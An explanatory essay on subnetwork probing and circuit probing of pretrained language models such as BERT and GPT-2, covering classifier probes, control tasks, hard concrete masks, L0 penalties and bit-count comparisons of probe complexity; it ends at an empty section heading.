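# Subnetwork probing and circuit probing of pretrained language models

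## Why probe a language model with a mask instead of a classifier?

Subnetwork probing and circuit probing are methods for studying what a trained neural network has learned. Both leave the network's weights unchanged and learn a mask, a set of numbers that multiply parts of the network. Each number ends as 0, which switches its part off, or 1, which keeps it. Researchers use subnetwork probing to test whether what remains can do a labelled linguistic task, such as tagging each word as a noun, verb or adjective. They use circuit probing to test whether some part of the network computes a hypothesized quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Both methods are meant to address weaknesses in an older and much more common method, which trains a small classifier on the network's internal activity and treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of what the network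 knows.

### What a transformer is made of

Most of the networks are pretrained transformers, such as BERT (Google, 2018) and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In the base version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then compares the query with the keys of all the tokens and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. A fourth matrix transforms the result. The MLP block processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a simple non-linear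 function and multiplying by a second matrix.

The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. This vector holds the sum of the embedding and the blocks' outputs so far, though BERT also rescales it after each addition. The weights are the entries of the matrices and the embedding table. BERT-base has about 109 million of them, roughly a fifth in the embeddings. Researchers who work on masks often call one column of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP block a "neuron", and a mask keeps or removes the whole column.

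During pretraining, which sets a model's weights, BERT learns by predicting words hidden from a text, and GPT-2 by predicting the next word. Neither model is taught to label nouns and verbs, so researchers ask whether they learn the distinction anyway. To study this, they freeze the model, holding its weights fixed so that only its activations, the vectors inside it, vary with the input. A frozen model learns nothing during the study, so anything they find in it should have been there before, provided the tool they attach to the model is reliable.

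### A classifier on top, and what it may learn by itself

The word "book" is a verb in "they book a table" and a noun in "they read a book". To test whether BERT's activations encode this difference, a researcher runs both sentences, and thousands more that linguists have tagged by part of speech, through the model and collects the vector **h** that the last layer produces for each word. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a classifier probe, to predict the tag *t* from **h** alone. The simplest is linear, *p*(*t* | **h**) = softmax(**Wh**), where **W** is a matrix with one row per tag and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts **W** while BERT's weights stay frozen. An MLP probe adds one hidden layer between **h** and the tags. If the probe tags new sentences well, researchers usually conclude that BERT's activations encode part of speech.

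But the vector for "book" also encodes which word it is, so a flexible classifier can learn from the tagged examples which words tend to be nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. The probes in common use are expressive. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, reading the 1,024-number vectors of ELMo (a 2018 recurrent language model), has over a million weights, more than the roughly 950,000 labelled words in the standard English training set. Memorizing words also works well for predicting part of speech. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) built a lookup table from the training labels alone, and it tagged 86% of English test words correctly.

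Linear probes are less able to learn the task themselves, but they may miss information that the network contains. Pretraining doesn't require a network to encode information in a form that a linear classifier can read.

Between 2018 and 2020 researchers proposed several ways to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. One is to run the same probe on an untrained model. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with recurrent networks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. The untrained network was 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging, and 8 behind on a harder grammatical task with 1,327 tags. With 1% of the labelled data, it fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. They explained the untrained network's high scores on the full data by suggesting that a probe with plenty of examples memorizes configurations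 of neighbouring words. To check this, they tested how well probes could identify nearby words, and untrained networks gave better results than any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels and left the model unchanged. In their control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts, so "book" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so a probe can score well only by memorizing each word's tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra flexibility helped it almost entirely with memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered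 its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in a control task, so the best way to solve the control is pure memorization, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, which means the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count characters, skips control tasks because the test words never occur in the probe's training data, so the probe can't memorize them. This approach works for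 spelling but less well for part of speech, where word identity is a legitimate clue.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. With a shared classifier, sending the labels takes −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | **h***ᵢ*) bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob also needs the classifier, so the total has to account for it. In the online version of the scheme, Alice sends the first 0.1% of labels uncompressed, both of them train a probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next portion, repeating this through the dataset. A regularity that the probe learns from a few examples shortens the message more than one it can only memorize,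 because the savings start earlier. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the other version of the scheme, which counts the bits for the probe's weights directly, gave 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones. Comparing accuracies at that layer gave the wrong result in eight of ten probe settings, and comparing description lengths never did. The measure still depends on how one encodes the probe's weights, and Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always choose an encoding that favours some probes over others.

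Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes of different complexity, plotting accuracy against complexity, and keeping those that no other probe beats on both counts, the Pareto frontier. Either quantity alone is misleading. The accuracy of the best possible probe reflects the information in the sentence, not the model, because the activations hold no more information about a linguistic label than the sentence does. The simplest probes do best on a code that merely identifies each word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such a code beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity by one measure, a result that Pimentel and colleagues call counter-intuitive and attribute to the task. BERT did better on full dependency parsing, which requires working out which word each word in a sentence depends on. For English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for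 fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) accepts this criticism but argues that probes can still compare models, because if two models have vectors of the same size and are given the same probe, any difference in score must come from the models. This seems insufficient, because the models may differ in something other than the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang trained identical linear probes on two layers of ELMo. The lower layer had higher accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%), but the upper layer had higher selectivity (31.4 to 26.0). The scores differ because the layers differ, but the lower layer's lead in accuracy may reflect only how easily a probe can identify the word there.

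### Removing parts instead of adding them

These remedies all keep the added classifier and try to measure or limit what it contributes. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead search inside the model for a subnetwork that does the task. They use gradient descent to choose a mask that sets some of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks to zero. For example, a mask of 0, 1, 1, 0 turns the weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 into 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0. Because a mask can select pretrained weights but cannot write new ones, it should have less room to learn the task on its own. Cao and colleagues test that claim with untrained models and by counting the bits each probe needs. Their method replaces only the flexible part of the probe. For part-of-speech tagging, the subnetwork still feeds a linear layer trained to fit the tags.

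A successful subnetwork shows that part of a model can do the task, but not that the full model does it that way. With some weights masked out, the network might produce part-of-speech tags through a computation that the full network never performs. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, a 2023 paper, addresses the narrower question of whether part of a model computes a particular variable. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that writes "are" has presumably computed that "keys" is plural. The number of the subject is then an intermediate variable, a quantity computed on the way to the answer. A classifier probe might decode it from the residual stream even if no later block uses it. Circuit probing learns a mask that picks out the weights that compute the variable, and researchers can then switch those weights off (ablation) and see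 whether the model gets worse at choosing the verb.

### Masks began as a way of teaching

Engineers used masks to teach networks new tasks before anyone used them to inspect networks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) wanted one image classifier to handle many tasks without forgetting the old ones. They froze VGG-16, a network pretrained on the thousand categories of the ImageNet photo collection, and learned a separate mask and a new final layer for each task. A mask takes one bit per weight to store, about 3% of the network's size. They compared this method with training only a linear classifier on the frozen network's features and with fine-tuning a whole copy of the network for each task. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

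| New task | Linear classifier only | Mask | Separate fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36.49 | 20.99 | 21.30 |
| Cars | 54.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 |
| Flowers | 20.01 | 7.19 | 7.35 |
| Paintings by artist | 49.53 | 29.91 | 29.84 |
| Sketches | 58.53 | 22.70 | 23.54 |

The left-hand column gives, in effect, the results of a linear probe on the frozen network, which correctly classifies fewer than half of the images in a set of 196 kinds of car. The mask classifies 88% correctly using the same weights. Either the network already held the knowledge needed to distinguish the cars in a form the linear classifier could not use, or training the mask added it. We cannot determine which from the error rates alone.

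Masking can also stand in for fine-tuning in pretrained language models. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, learned masks for BERT and two of its relatives on eleven tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, and matched fine-tuning. They even learned a mask for the final classifier layer instead of training its randomly initialized weights. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, found that setting some of BERT's weights to zero can replace fine-tuning, and that surprisingly many of the resulting sparse models are good solutions. If good subnetworks are that common, finding one for a given task is weaker evidence that pretraining built anything for that task.

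Cao and colleagues cite all three papers but state a different purpose, to "reveal what the model already captures, rather than learn new tasks". The pretrained weights do matter for masking. Mallya and colleagues found that a well-initialized network was crucial, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, masks that initially switched off 95% of BERT's weights did badly, presumably because they discarded most of what BERT had learned in pretraining. But fine-tuning also depends on good pretrained weights, and researchers don't treat a fine-tuned model's accuracy as a measure of what the original model captured. To support the claim that a mask reveals what a model already captures, a researcher has to show that the same procedure fails on a network that doesn't capture it.

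## How does subnetwork probing find a subnetwork?

Subnetwork probing searches for a subnetwork by ordinary training. Cao and colleagues freeze BERT-base and attach one adjustable number, θ, to each part that a mask may remove. They add a small classification head, which turns BERT's final vectors into labels, and train the θs and the head together on labelled sentences. The probe computes cls(*g*(*x*; φ ∗ **Z**)), where *x* is the sentence, *g* is BERT, φ stands for its frozen weights, **Z** is the mask, ∗ multiplies each weight by its mask value and cls is the head. BERT runs its layers in order with the masked weights, so removing a part of layer 2 changes what layers 3 to 12 receive.

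### What one mask value covers

A mask value can cover a single weight or a whole block of them. Cao and colleagues count 72 matrices in BERT's attention and MLP blocks, six per layer, and treat each as 768 by 768. One mask value per matrix gives 72 values, one per column gives 55,296, and one per weight gives about 42 million. (BERT's two MLP matrices in each layer are actually four times that size, so the real number of weights is about twice as high.) Cao and colleagues also try six sizes in between, from blocks of 192 columns down to runs of 6 weights within a column, to see how accuracy changes as the mask gets finer. Their other experiments all use columns, the "neurons" of the previous section.

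Each column of a weight matrix holds the weights that multiply one number in the input vector. Switching off column 300 of a query matrix stops the 300th input number from affecting that matrix's output. The key and value matrices in the same block can still use that number because they have their own mask values. The mask does not apply to the embeddings, so every word still enters the network with its full vector.

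### Why the mask cannot be 0 or 1 from the start

Gradient descent can't train a rule that keeps a unit when its θ is above zero and removes it otherwise. It adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would respond to a tiny change in it, and moving θ from 0.30 to 0.31 would leave the unit on and the loss unchanged. The gradient is zero everywhere except at θ = 0, where it doesn't exist. Trying every mask isn't feasible either, because the number of possible combinations of 55,296 on-off choices has more than 16,000 digits.

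Cao and colleagues took their solution from work on making networks smaller. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) removes weights during training by learning the weights and the on-off gates together. It first treats each gate as a coin flip whose odds the network learns. The average loss over many flips changes smoothly with the odds, but each flip is still 0 or 1, so the gradient has no direct path back to the odds. One can estimate the gradient from the losses of random flips, but the estimates are very noisy. One can also use the hard switch to compute the loss and ignore it when computing the gradient, but the resulting gradient is biased.

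A third option replaces the coin with a random number from the binary concrete distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, usually near one of the ends. This gives a usable gradient, but the number is never exactly 0. That would be a serious flaw in a probe, because a model that keeps every unit, even with some scaled down to 3%, is not a subnetwork.

### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues fix this by stretching the concrete distribution a little beyond 0 and 1 and then cutting off the overhang. Cao and colleagues use the same construction. Each time they need a mask value for a unit, they compute

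*U* ~ Uniform(0, 1)

*S* = σ((log(*U* / (1 − *U*)) + θ) / β)

*Z* = min(1, max(0, *S*(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *U* is the source of randomness, and θ shifts the result towards 1 if it is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. The temperature β controls how closely the values cluster near 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, *S* becomes a random choice between 0 and 1, and the gradient disappears. The last line stretches *S* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

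Suppose a unit has θ = 0 and β = 2/3, the temperature that Louizos and colleagues used. (Cao and colleagues do not state theirs.) A draw of *U* = 0.4 gives *S* ≈ 0.35 and *Z* ≈ 0.32, so the unit's weights are scaled to about a third of their normal value on that pass. A draw of *U* = 0.1 gives *S* ≈ 0.036 and a stretched value of about −0.057, so *Z* is exactly 0. The stretched value is zero or less whenever *S* is at most 1/12, which happens when *U* is below about 0.168. The unit is therefore completely off in about 17% of draws, completely on in about 17% by symmetry, and partly on in the remaining 66% or so.

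As θ moves away from zero, the unit becomes more decided. The same calculation gives these probabilities at β = 2/3.

| θ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |
| −2 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 92% |

All the randomness in *Z* comes from *U*, which doesn't depend on θ. Once *U* is drawn, *Z* is a deterministic function of θ, and the gradient passes through it. For instance, at θ = 0 and *U* = 0.5, raising θ by 0.1 raises *Z* by about 0.045. The update raises θ if scaling up the column's weights would lower the loss on the current sentences, and lowers θ if it would raise the loss.

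When a draw lands on exactly 0 or 1, small changes in θ have no effect on *Z*, so the unit gets no signal from the task on that pass. Louizos and colleagues accept this limitation and point out that the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs, blocks gradients in the same way. For a unit at θ = 4, only about 8% of draws carry a task signal. Training can still reverse an early decision about a unit, but only slowly.

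### The objective

Accuracy alone wouldn't produce a small subnetwork, because nothing would discourage the mask from keeping units that make no difference. The objective therefore adds a penalty on the number of units kept:

(1/|*D*|) Σ E[*L*(*f*(*x*; φ ∗ **Z**), *y*)] + λ*R*(θ)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss *L*, averaged over the labelled examples (*x*, *y*) in the dataset *D*, where *f* is the masked model and its head. E is the average over random masks. Cao and colleagues estimate it from one random mask at a time, which is noisy but takes little compute, and the noise averages out over many steps.

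*R*(θ) is the L0 penalty. An L0 norm counts how many numbers in a list are not zero, whatever their size, unlike penalties that charge more for larger numbers and so shrink everything. A raw count has the same jump as the on-off switch, but the *expected* count does not. A unit is non-zero when *S* exceeds 1/12, and the probability of that has a simple formula, so the penalty is

*R*(θ) = (1/*d*) Σ σ(θᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ)) = (1/*d*) Σ σ(θᵢ + β log 11)

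where *d* is the number of mask parameters. For the unit at θ = 0 and β = 2/3, the formula gives σ(1.60), or 0.83, which matches the 17% chance of being off. Cao and colleagues write *R* as the expected L0 norm of θ, though what the formula measures is the expected share of mask values that are not zero.

*R* is a share between 0 and 1, so λ is the penalty for keeping the whole network. With λ = 1 and 55,296 neurons, removing one neuron that was certain to be on lowers the penalty by about 0.00002, so a neuron is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the average task loss by more than that. The penalty also pushes down every θ at every step, even when a unit's draws are exactly 1 and it gets no gradient from the task loss. The θ of a unit that the task doesn't need therefore tends to fall until the unit is off.

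### The training recipe

Cao and colleagues train for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, on all tasks. They change λ, the weight on the size penalty, during training. They describe this as a departure from earlier work, meant to improve the search. λ stays at 0 for the first quarter of training, rises linearly to its maximum over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. This probably helps because training can adjust the θs to reflect how useful each unit is before the penalty forces a choice between units. The main accuracy experiments use a maximum λ of 1, and other runs go up to 125.

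The optimizer is Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This probably matters for the mask, since the penalty's gradient for any one neuron is tiny. The learning rate is 0.2 for the θs, 4,000 times the head's rate of 0.00005. Both rates increase linearly over the first 10% of the data. A θ has to change by several units before its neuron is reliably on or off, as the table above shows, and at the head's learning rate it would hardly change in 30 epochs. Cao and colleagues also use the head's rate for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT.

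None of this needs much hardware. They ran the experiments on a single 12-gigabyte GPU in Google Colab.

### Three tasks and their heads

The tasks are part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named entity recognition, all in English. For tagging and parsing, Cao and colleagues use the Universal Dependencies dataset, with 12,541 training sentences and 2,002 development sentences. Named entity recognition means finding names in a text and labelling them as people, places, organizations and so on. For this task, they use 13,862 training examples and 3,235 test examples from a 2003 competition run by CoNLL, a conference on language learning.

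Tagging and entity recognition each need one label per token, so the head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax. During training, dropout randomly zeroes 10% of the head's inputs. Tagging is scored by accuracy and entity recognition by F1, which combines the share of predicted names that are right with the share of real names that the model finds.

A linear layer can't do parsing, because the label depends on two words. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the parser has to connect "keys" to its head elsewhere in the sentence and name the relation between them. Cao and colleagues use a biaffine head, which Dozat and Manning introduced in 2016. It scores every pair of words by multiplying both words' vectors with a learned matrix and adding linear terms, then picks the best-scoring head for each word. They report the labelled attachment score, which counts a word as correct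 only if both its head and its relation are right.

The mask and the penalty don't apply to these heads, and both kinds of head start untrained. The final score therefore depends on both the subnetwork and the classifier, which have adapted to each other over 30 epochs. The biaffine head compares words with each other, so it can contribute more to the score than a linear head can. This makes a comparison with an untrained model even more important for parsing than for tagging.

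### From a soft mask to a subnetwork

After training, the researcher must use each unit's θ to decide whether the unit stays. The mask can no longer be random, because drawing a new one for every sentence would not give a fixed subnetwork. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(θ) − 0.1)). This gives exactly 0 for θ below about −2.4 and exactly 1 for θ above about 2.4, but values in between give fractions, such as 0.78 for θ = 1. Fractional values are fine for compression, where only the zeros save computation, but identifying a subnetwork requires every value to be 0 or 1.

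Cao and colleagues do not describe this last step, but they count one bit per mask value when they measure complexity, which only makes sense if each value ends as 0 or 1. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, restate the algorithm and add that a threshold turns each value into 0 or 1 when they run the trained probe. With the noise-free formula and a threshold of 0.5, this would keep every unit whose θ is above zero.

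Thresholding can change the network's accuracy, because training lowers the average loss over many soft, random masks, while the final network uses one hard mask that training may never have sampled. Thresholding makes little difference if nearly all the θs have moved far from zero, but if many are still near zero, it turns half-on units fully on or off. It is safer to measure accuracy after thresholding.

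*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a Python library that makes subnetwork probing easier to reuse. It works with BERT, GPT-2 and several image models, and it can mask either weights or neurons. It also offers continuous sparsification, an alternative way to learn masks without random draws. Circuit probing uses this method. As a baseline, the library can remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, so researchers can check whether a learned mask does better.

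### Adapting the method to circuit discovery

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) adapt the method to find circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour in a language model. For example, GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, and the aim is to find the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and MLPs responsible. They mask whole heads and MLPs instead of weights, and drop the classification head, since the model already predicts the next word. The loss becomes the KL divergence, Σ *G*(*y*) log(*G*(*y*)/*H*(*y*)), which measures how far the masked model's probabilities *H* for the next word *y* are from the full model's probabilities *G*. The subnetwork is now trained to reproduce the model's predictions, right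 or wrong, instead of human labels. They also replace a removed component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour, instead of zero. They cite one argument for this, that zeros put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. A component with mask value *m* outputs *m* times its normal output plus (1 − *m*) times its corrupted one, and they round *m* to 0 or 1 at the end. They keep the learning rate constant and repeat the search with dozens of values of λ, from 0.01 to 250, to get circuits of different sizes.

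The AutoCircuit library works at a finer level, giving a mask value to each connection between components. Its documentation page, *Subnetwork probing*, describes the algorithm as "loosely" based on Cao and colleagues'. The algorithm keeps the hard concrete distribution, which the page describes as often critical for strong performance. The starting value of the mask parameters can also affect the outcome, and the default is the one Cao and colleagues used. If the user sets a target circuit size, the penalty applies only to connections beyond that number. The algorithm ranks the connections by their learned values instead of returning a finished mask, so the user can choose the cut-off afterwards.

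## Is a mask a lower-capacity probe than a classifier?

The case for subnetwork probing depends on a mask learning less by itself than a classifier does. Cao and colleagues claim that their probe has many fewer free parameters than an MLP probe. To compare the two on the same scale, they count the bits needed to transmit each trained probe, an idea they take from Voita and Titov.

### Counting the bits

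Cao and colleagues use a uniform code, which gives every possible value of a parameter a codeword of the same length. A mask value is 0 or 1, so it takes one bit. A weight in an MLP probe is a real number, so its code length depends on its range and precision. A weight between *a* and *b*, specified to within ε, takes log₂((*b* − *a*)/ε) bits. For instance, a weight between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/128 has 256 possible values and takes 8 bits. To avoid choosing a precision, they plot one curve with 1 bit per MLP weight and another with 32 bits.

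Their MLP probe computes ReLU(LayerNorm(**UV**ᵀ**h**)) from BERT's final vector **h** and passes the result to a classification head. **U** and **V** each have 768 rows and *r* columns, so the probe has 1,536*r* weights. Lowering the rank *r* makes the probe simpler. The budgets below for some of their masks and MLP ranks are based on their count of 72 matrices of 768 by 768.

| Probe | Trained numbers | Bits |
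|---|---|---|
| Mask, one value per matrix | 72 | 72 |
| Mask, one value per 24 columns | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Mask, one value per neuron (column) | 55,296 | 55,296 |
| Mask, one value per 192 weights | 221,184 | 221,184 |
| Mask, one value per 24 weights | 1,769,472 | 1,769,472 |
| Mask, one value per weight | 42,467,328 | 42,467,328 |
| MLP probe, rank 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP probe, rank 10 | 15,360 | 15,360 to 491,520 |
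| MLP probe, rank 768 (full) | 1,179,648 | 1,179,648 to 37,748,736 |

A neuron mask takes 21 times fewer bits than the full-rank MLP probe if each probe weight counts as 1 bit, and 683 times fewer if each counts as 32 bits. A weight mask takes more bits than the probe in both cases. So the claim of low complexity holds for masks over neurons or coarser units, but not for weight masks. This matters for other studies because many of them mask single weights. Zhao and colleagues do so, and Kumon and Yanaka define the method with one mask value per weight.

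### Accuracy at each budget

Cao and colleagues plotted accuracy against bits for a mask and an MLP probe on pretrained BERT. The mask was more accurate at every budget, even when each MLP weight was counted as 1 bit. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, the mask kept high accuracy at 72 bits, when it can only remove whole matrices. The MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. At the default settings, the neuron mask outscored the full-rank MLP probe by 93.4 to 90.3 on tagging, 86.9 to 76.7 on parsing and 87.9 to 84.8 on named entity recognition.

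The mask's lead over the MLP probe depends on the size penalty. The scores above use a maximum λ of 1. At 5, the mask is slightly behind the MLP probe on entity recognition (84.5), and at 125 it is behind on all three tasks. All these masks take 55,296 bits to describe, because a uniform code uses the same number of bits however many neurons the mask keeps. A better code would use fewer bits for a sparse mask, about 26,000 if it keeps 10% of the neurons.

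The low end of the curves seems to me the least convincing part of the comparison, because shrinking the budget restricts the classification head's input much more for the MLP probe than for the mask. A 72-bit mask still gives the head all 768 numbers of BERT's final vector, while everything the head receives from a rank-*r* MLP probe has to pass through *r* numbers. At rank 1, **UV**ᵀ**h** is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, which leaves only the sign of that number. The head therefore receives, in effect, one of two possible vectors and can predict at most two tags.

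The drop near 20,000 bits must be on the 1-bit curve, since at 32 bits even a rank-1 probe takes more than that. On the 1-bit curve, 20,000 bits corresponds to a rank of about 13. The dataset has 17 part-of-speech tags, and a linear classifier for 17 tags may need up to 16 directions in **h**. So for tagging, the MLP probe probably gets worse there because it discards information that even a linear classifier would use. An MLP probe that added its output to **h** instead of replacing **h** would avoid the problem.

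The MLP probe may also be undertrained. Cao and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.00005, the same as for fine-tuning BERT, whereas Voita and Titov used 0.001 for their standard MLP probes. A probe that starts from random weights has to change more during training than a pretrained model does. Thirty epochs may have been enough to make up for the low learning rate, but a search over learning rates would show whether they were.

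### The head that nobody counts

Neither curve includes the classification head, which for tagging is a linear layer with 768 inputs and 17 outputs, or about 13,000 weights. The probe that "achieves high accuracy with 72 bits" therefore has 72 binary mask entries plus 13,000 trained weights, which take at least 13,000 bits to encode even at one bit per weight.

Both probes have the same head, so counting it in both doesn't change the difference between them. This reply is right for the large budgets. With the head included, a neuron mask still takes about 17 times fewer bits than a full-rank MLP probe at 1 bit per weight. At the small budgets, most of the learning happens in the head, so the head with a mask should be compared with the head alone. Cao and colleagues report the MLP probe and full fine-tuning as baselines, but not the head on an unmasked BERT, which would count as zero bits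 on their scale. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the accuracy at 72 bits comes from the mask.

### What a bit count can and cannot show

A probe that takes *b* bits to transmit can be one of at most 2^*b* probes, which limits how much it can memorize. There are 17^*N* ways to assign 17 tags to *N* words, so a probe that can store any assignment needs about 4.1*N* bits. Thus 72 switches can store arbitrary tags for at most 17 words, a neuron mask for about 13,500, and a weight mask for about 10 million. These limits hold however large the frozen network is, because its weights are fixed before anyone sees the labels. A low bit count therefore limits what the mask can memorize, but not what the head can.

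A probe with a high bit count may use much less than its maximum capacity. Voita and Titov call the straightforward codes for a deep network's parameters "highly inefficient" and instead use a variational code, which uses fewer bits on weights whose exact values don't matter. On ELMo's first contextual layer, they probed for part of speech with an MLP that had two hidden layers and about 2 million weights. Under a uniform code, those weights would take at least 2,000 kilobits. Their code sent both the labels and the probe in 85 kilobits. The same probe took 470 kilobits on random tags, still far below 2,000.

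So 1 bit per weight isn't a lower bound on the number of bits needed to encode the MLP probe, although Cao and colleagues treat it as one. With a better code, a full-rank MLP probe might take about as many bits as a neuron mask. But a better code would only shift the MLP probe's accuracy curve toward fewer bits, without raising it, and the neuron mask beats the full-rank MLP probe on all three tasks at the default penalty. The mask's advantage therefore depends on the code only at small bit budgets.

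A code for a probe's parameters doesn't count what else the receiver needs to use the probe. An MLP probe's receiver needs only BERT's final vectors, but a mask's receiver needs BERT itself and has to run the masked model on every sentence. Cao and colleagues mention this in a footnote as a strength, since their probe uses the entire model and not just its output. That is reasonable if the aim is to find what BERT has learned, because a middle layer may hold information that is no longer evident in the last layer. But as a result, the two probes select from very different sets of functions. One mask entry in an early layer affects every later layer, while one weight in an MLP probe adjusts a small function of a fixed vector. A mask may therefore be more expressive per bit.

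### How much masks can learn in theory

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives a counting argument for why masking a random network can produce a subnetwork that performs well. If a random subnetwork has some tiny probability *q* of being good enough at a task, the chance that none of *S* subnetworks is good enough is about (1 − *q*)^*S*. This chance approaches zero as the network gets wider, because *S* grows very quickly. A mask's bit count is the base-2 logarithm of the same *S*. For whole-matrix masks on BERT, *S* is about 5 × 10²¹, and for neuron masks it is vastly larger.

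*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that matches a given target network to within any chosen error. The target can be any ReLU network with bounded weights, and the random network must be twice as deep and sufficiently wide. The proof imitates each target weight by choosing, from many random two-step paths through the network, a pair whose combined weights are close to the right value (one path for positive inputs and one for negative) and masking out the rest. The subnetwork needs at most a constant factor more weights than the target. So in principle, masking the weights of a large enough random network can express whatever training the target's weights could.

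Masking whole neurons is much weaker than masking single weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues show that removing hidden units from a random network is equivalent to leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output layer. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of mask on the task of approximating a single ReLU neuron with *d* inputs and no bias term to within ε. Removing hidden units requires a random network with at least on the order of *d*/ε units when its output weights are fixed at 1, while removing single weights requires only on the order of *d* log(*d*/ε) units. If *d* is 768, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the lower bound for neuron masks a hundredfold and the requirement for weight masks by about half.

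This supports the distinction that the bit count makes between neuron and weight masks, but it doesn't transfer directly to BERT. A "neuron" in these theorems is a hidden unit with all its connections, while Cao and colleagues remove only one column of one matrix. The proofs also assume no training after masking. Ferré and colleagues note that if the output weights could be refit, removing neurons would amount to selecting random features and learning how to combine them. Subnetwork probing does roughly this, since it trains a linear head along with the mask. So the head, which the bit count omits, makes a neuron mask stronger than the lower bounds suggest.

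Existence proofs also don't show that gradient descent will find the subnetwork, and Malach and colleagues show that finding the best weight mask is computationally hard in general. In practice, training does find good masks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built each layer of a translation model by applying a different mask to the same random weights. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU on two benchmarks, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. With fixed pretrained embeddings, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the scores of ordinary trained transformers.

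Pretrained models can also learn new tasks through masking, as the earlier comparisons with fine-tuning showed. Zhao and colleagues plotted the final vectors for movie reviews and found that positive and negative reviews overlapped in pretrained BERT but were almost linearly separable after masking. Their mask used 1 bit per weight and made much the same change as fine-tuning, which used 32. Bits therefore don't measure how much a model can learn through a probe, at least among probes this large. Cao and colleagues' defence is that these were weight masks, while their own claims rest on neuron masks. I think this defence is right but incomplete, because nobody seems to have shown how many switches, between 55,296 and 42 million, a mask needs before BERT can learn a new task through it.

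### The missing control task

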